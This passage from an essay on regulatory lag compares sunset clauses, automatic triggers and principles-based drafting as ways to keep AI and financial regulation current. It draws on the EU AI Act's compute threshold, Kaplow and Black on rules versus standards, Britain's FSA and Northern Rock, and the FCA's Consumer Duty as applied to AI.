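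Some thresholds already adjust automatically. For about four decades, the main federal disclosure rules for consumer credit exempted most loans above $25,000. The Dodd–Frank Act raised the limit to $50,000 and tied it to inflation, so regulators only have to calculate each adjustment. The limit will rise from $73,400 to $76,300 in January 2027.

### Reviews and the computing threshold in the EU AI Act

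The duties in the AI Act have no expiry date. As adopted in 2024, the act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2029, and every four years after that, the Commission must evaluate the whole act.

If a review found a serious gap, closing it would still require the usual legislative process. The act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply 4.3 years after the Commission proposed the act. If the Commission proposed a revision in August 2029 and the process took as long, the new duties would apply from around the end of 2033, more than nine years after the act entered into force.

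The Commission has a faster way to change the act's computing threshold of 10^25 operations. It can adopt a "delegated act", which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also apply the duties for the most powerful models to a model below the threshold, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is not dangerous. The power to amend has a weak sunset clause, because it lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects.

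The harder problem is deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold. Suppose better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. A model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2024 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2027. The Commission would have to lower the threshold 27-fold to keep covering the same abilities, but raise it to cover only the few most advanced models, since Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above it by June 2025. Indexing financial thresholds to prices works because people agree that they should hold a firm's real size constant. There is no such agreement on what an AI threshold should hold constant, so official judgement is safer than a formula for now.

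### Which designs suit AI

A five-year sunset clause would work badly for a US law on frontier AI. If Congress passed the law in July 2027, it would expire in July 2032, the year in which any duties left to an agency would probably start, so the law could lapse before it had been tried. Counting the five years from the day the duties apply would avoid this.

Another option is to keep Romano's panel and automatic vote but drop the expiry, so that the law continues if the vote fails. Kysar (2019) explains in *Dynamic Legislation* that special procedures can avoid the filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block most bills. Without an expiry date, an outdated duty could survive a deadlock, but that risk is probably worth taking for duties such as reporting accidents, which go out of date slowly. Expiry dates are better suited to exemptions, such as permission to test a system under lighter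 checks, because the ordinary rule returns if nobody acts.

Automatic triggers could save the most time, but AI would need a different design from the countercyclical capital buffer, which gives banks up to a year to meet an increase and lets decreases take effect immediately. An AI regulator would need to tighten quickly and loosen slowly, so developers would have to prepare the stricter controls in advance. Numerical thresholds would also need frequent updating. At the current growth in AI chip sales, a threshold meant to track them would be off by a factor of about 100 after five years, the interval the Fed has in mind for revisiting its dollar thresholds.

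A trigger can adjust only what its drafters thought to include. If the EU had adopted the AI Act exactly as the Commission proposed it in 2021, the Commission could have added new uses to the high-risk list after ChatGPT appeared. It could not have imposed duties on general-purpose models as such, because the text contained no duties of that kind to amend.

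## Principles-based drafting

Principles-based drafting is meant to keep a rule from going out of date, whereas a sunset clause or an automatic trigger helps a regulator change one that already has. The regulator writes a broad duty, such as treating customers fairly, and leaves firms to work out how to meet it. Economists and American lawyers call such a duty a "standard", in contrast to a "rule". Such standards are different from the technical standards behind the EU AI Act.

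### One requirement, written twice

Suppose a regulator wants banks to check the models that help them decide on loans. It could write a detailed rule requiring a bank, before using a credit-scoring model, to test it on at least 10,000 past loans not used to build it, record the weight of every variable, and repeat the test once a year. Or it could write a principle requiring a bank to have good grounds for relying on any tool it uses to decide on loans, and to be able to give a refused applicant the real reasons.

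| What the bank uses | Under the detailed rule | Under the principle |
|---|---|---|
| A scorecard with 15 variables, rebuilt every few years | The bank knows exactly when it has done enough | The bank may wonder whether a test on 3,000 loans would do |
| A machine-learning model with 800 variables, retrained every week | The bank can comply, but by the next yearly test it has replaced the tested version about 50 times | The bank probably has to test much more often |
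| A language model that reads bank statements and recommends a decision | There are no separate variables to weigh, so the rule either bans the tool or, if lawyers decide it isn't a "credit-scoring model", misses it | The duty applies, but nobody has settled what counts as good grounds |
| An AI agent that negotiates the loan with the applicant | The rule covers the score at most | The duty covers the decision to lend, but probably not a false promise the agent makes along the way |

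The detailed rule can block a useful tool or miss a dangerous one. The principle holds up better, though it becomes vaguer as the technology gets newer, and the last row shows that even broad wording has limits.

### What rules and principles cost

Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the best-known economic account, distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, whereas a court or regulator decides what a standard requires afterwards. Rules therefore cost more to write, but standards cost more to apply because everyone affected has to predict what an official will later decide.

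Suppose a detailed rule costs €5 million to write and a principle €1 million. Working out what the law requires costs €1,000 each time under the rule and €5,000 under the principle. If people have to do this 300 times a year for ten years, the rule costs €8 million in total and the principle €16 million. But if the technology changes so fast that the regulator has to rewrite the rule every two years, the five versions cost €25 million, the total rises to €28 million, and the principle is cheaper. The two cost the same if the regulator has to rewrite the rule about every four years.

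Principles suit conduct that is rare or changing, and rules suit conduct that is common and stable. AI in finance is hard to place because it is both common and changing. For example, a large bank may score millions of applicants a year with a method it replaces every few months.

The example also assumes that the regulator rewrites the rule on time. US bank regulators took 15 years to replace their 2011 guidance on model risk, so the realistic alternative to a principle is often an outdated rule, which costs little to maintain but may do a lot of harm. This makes the case for principles stronger than the arithmetic suggests.

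A principle can become more specific as courts apply it. Once a court has held that a test on 3,000 loans was too small, for example, the next bank has something close to a rule. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 1997) also discusses precedent and how legal commands evolve.

### Why principles harden into rules

*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) describes seven paradoxes of the approach, several of which bear directly on speed. Principles let firms choose how to comply, but firms often all take the same cautious course. Principles need enforcement to be credible, but heavy enforcement makes firms demand detailed rules. Principles can build trust between a regulator and its firms, but they work well only where some trust already exists.

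Principles usually harden into rules in small steps. Suppose firms must give customers "reasonable notice" of a price rise. A nervous firm asks how long that is, and the regulator mentions in a speech that one good firm gives 30 days. Other firms copy it because nobody expects a fine for doing what the regulator praised. A few years later, firms treat 30 days as a rule, although the regulator never consulted on it.

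Black also distinguishes the wording of a rulebook from how a regulator behaves. Supervisors can treat a rulebook full of principles as a checklist, and they can apply detailed rules in a principles-based way. This distinction turned out to matter in Britain.

### The British trial before 2008

The Financial Services Authority (FSA) oversaw Britain's banks, insurers and markets. From December 2001, the firms it regulated had to obey eleven short principles, including duties to act with integrity, treat customers fairly and maintain adequate financial resources. The FSA could fine a firm for breaking a principle even if the firm had followed every detailed rule.

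The FSA could enforce its principles quickly. In August 2004 traders at Citigroup used a program to sell more than €11 billion of European government bonds in 18 seconds, then bought some of them back at lower prices. No detailed rule covered the tactic, but the FSA used its principles on skill, care and risk control to fine the bank almost £14 million in June 2005, less than a year later. By contrast, the American market access rule, which deals with faulty orders from trading programs, began to apply 4.5 years after automated trading became common.

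In 2007 the FSA set out to rely much more on principles, and on 1 November it replaced its detailed rulebook on firms' conduct with a shorter one. By then Northern Rock had failed. Ordinary deposits had financed less than a quarter of its business, and from 14 September customers queued to withdraw their money.

The FSA's internal auditors reviewed its supervision of Northern Rock in March 2008. They found that supervisors had engaged too little with the bank, that managers had not checked the supervisors' work, and that the FSA had put too few resources into it. The bank was on a three-year review cycle, the longest the FSA used, and had no programme for reducing its risks. A year later Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2010)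 traces how the FSA moved to what it called intensive supervision and talked about outcomes instead of principles.

In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford (2010) defends principles-based regulation, arguing that the crisis exposed regulators' lack of capacity more than a flaw in writing law as principles. Much of the evidence supports Ford. The duty to maintain adequate resources covered Northern Rock's funding, but the FSA did not use it. The bank's capital requirement came from the detailed Basel rules, under which the FSA let it use internal models in June 2007, weeks before the trouble began. Large American lenders also failed, under a much longer rulebook.

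I would not let the drafting off entirely, though.

Principles-based drafting made weak supervision easier to overlook. Anyone can see whether a bank meets a numerical test such as the liquidity coverage ratio, but whether its resources are "adequate" is a matter of opinion. The same weakness affected penalties. In April 2010 the FSA fined two former Northern Rock executives £504,000 and £140,000 for misreporting mortgage arrears, which is a question of fact, but nobody was fined for the bank's fragile funding.

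### The Consumer Duty and AI

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) took over regulating firms' conduct in 2013 and has since returned to broad duties. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. According to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA clarifies expectations on the consumer duty*, this means suitable products, fair value, clear communication and accessible support. A separate regime makes named senior managers personally accountable for their part of the business.

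The FCA first proposed the Consumer Duty in May 2021, and from 31 July 2023 it applied to products on sale. That took 2.2 years, about half the median for the financial rules with a public timetable. The central duty is one sentence long, but the guidance that came with it runs to more than 100 pages.

The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on these existing frameworks, which it considers the best approach to a fast-moving technology. An AI system that recommends unsuitable loans can therefore already put a firm in breach. Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance* suggests that the duty could also push firms to disclose their use of AI to customers and to check that it does not discriminate against vulnerable people.

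Some respondents to a consultation on financial advice asked for defined standards on transparency, suitability and liability for AI, but the FCA replied that its frameworks could already handle the risks (Mortgage Solutions, *Consumer Duty and SMCR already able to manage AI advice risks*, 2025). In *FCA review into the long term impact of AI*, the lobby group TheCityUK asked for "targeted clarity" on how the duties apply to particular uses. It also worried that clarification would harden into prescriptive rules, much as Black had predicted.

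Parliament's Treasury Committee took up the complaint in January 2026 in *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). It accused the authorities of a wait-and-see approach that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm, and told the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year. In April, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the label, mainly on the grounds that existing rules already apply to AI (Wiles, *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*, 2026).

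Both sides had a point. The duties did apply, so the FCA didn't need to wait for new powers. But duties have less effect when firms don't know how to meet them, and the FCA had been slow to explain how. Its 2024 update on AI mostly listed the relevant existing rules.

The FCA published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026, within the Committee's deadline. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026) reports that the examples cover the Consumer Duty, governance and operational resilience, and that firms had found it hard to apply the old framework to untested uses. On 24 November, the FCA set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). These expectations are addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

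A review for the FCA by its executive director Sheldon Mills, published in July, found the framework sound but under strain, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026). One strain is that a principle binds only the firms a regulator oversees. People increasingly ask general chatbots about money, and Scottish Legal News' *FCA weighs AI regulation as review warns of risks to financial consumers* reported that the FCA is considering whether to oversee tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Better wording of the Consumer Duty won't help people who use a chatbot whose developer is outside the FCA's remit.

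### What happened to SR 11-7

The definition of a model in SR 11-7, the American guidance on model risk, was broad enough to cover machine learning without amendment, but not broad enough to cover chatbots.

The agencies excluded generative AI from the guidance's 2026 successor instead of keeping and extending the broad approach. Banks had complained that they didn't know how the guidance applied to AI, and excluding generative AI was a quicker response than explaining how the guidance applied.

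The Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk for banks don't depend on a particular technology, but the Bank deliberately included factors relevant to AI and planned to build on the principles in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). How long a principle keeps up with technology therefore depends on whether the regulator is willing to keep applying it.

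### Where the delay goes

When a principle is already in force, the recognition and drafting lags can disappear. Those two stages made up 83% of the total lag in the financial rules with a public timetable, so the potential reduction is large. Measured by the six dates used for the financial cases, the UK's lag on AI agents would be zero or negative, because the Consumer Duty applied before banks used the agents.

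That figure would flatter the FCA. Firms still have to find out what the principle requires of them, and in three British cases this took years:

| Duty | In force | When firms got a usable answer | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat customers fairly | December 2001 | July 2006, when the FSA published six outcomes it expected | 4.6 |
| The FSA's principles, applied to payment protection insurance | January 2005 | April 2011, when the High Court upheld the FSA's approach | 6.3 |
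| Consumer Duty, applied to AI | July 2023 | October 2026, when the FCA published examples | 3.2 |

These delays are about as long as the recognition and drafting lags of ordinary rules, which had medians of 3.4 and 2.7 years. The EU AI Act similarly moved its delay into technical standards.

The insurance case shows that a principle can still protect customers in the meantime. Banks sold the policies alongside loans, often to people who could never have claimed on them. The banks argued in court that the FSA could not use its principles to demand more than its detailed rules required, and lost. They eventually paid customers about £38 billion, including for sales made years before the judgment. A new detailed rule would normally have protected only later customers. The banks also complained that the FSA was judging them by requirements nobody had spelled out. That complaint had some basis,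 and it follows directly from Kaplow's definition.

Compensation works for mis-sold insurance because money can largely repair the harm. It would do little after a bank run, and less after an AI accident that killed people. Where harm is irreversible, someone has to specify what the principle requires before firms act, which involves much of the work of writing a rule.

### What a regulator needs

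A principle shifts work from the people who draft law to the people who supervise firms, so a regulator needs enough supervisors. Ford stresses their numbers, expertise and access to information. In 2008 the SEC had seven people to examine the parent companies of the largest American investment banks, under a programme that relied heavily on the banks' own models. Supervisors of AI also have to understand systems that change between visits. The FCA is starting to use AI agents in its supervision, which may help with the volume of work. It still needs staff who can tell when a firm's explanation is wrong.

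Overseers need access to firms because most evidence of whether a firm complies with a principle is inside the firm. Nobody can judge whether a bank has good grounds for trusting a model without seeing the bank's tests. The FCA gets some of this access through schemes in which firms try out AI under its supervision, and it can demand records from the firms it regulates. Outside evaluators of frontier AI in the United States have no such right and depend on what developers agree to show them.

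Sanctions have to be credible in ordinary cases as well as scandals. Under SR 26-2, supervisors no longer criticize banks for ignoring the guidance, so a bank that finds a principle inconvenient has little reason to follow it until something goes badly wrong. Britain's senior managers regime, by contrast, exposes named individuals to personal sanctions.

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have made a principle, the duty to take reasonable care, central to AI law. Without a regulator able to inspect models and define reasonable care, the courts would probably have had to define it after the first disaster.
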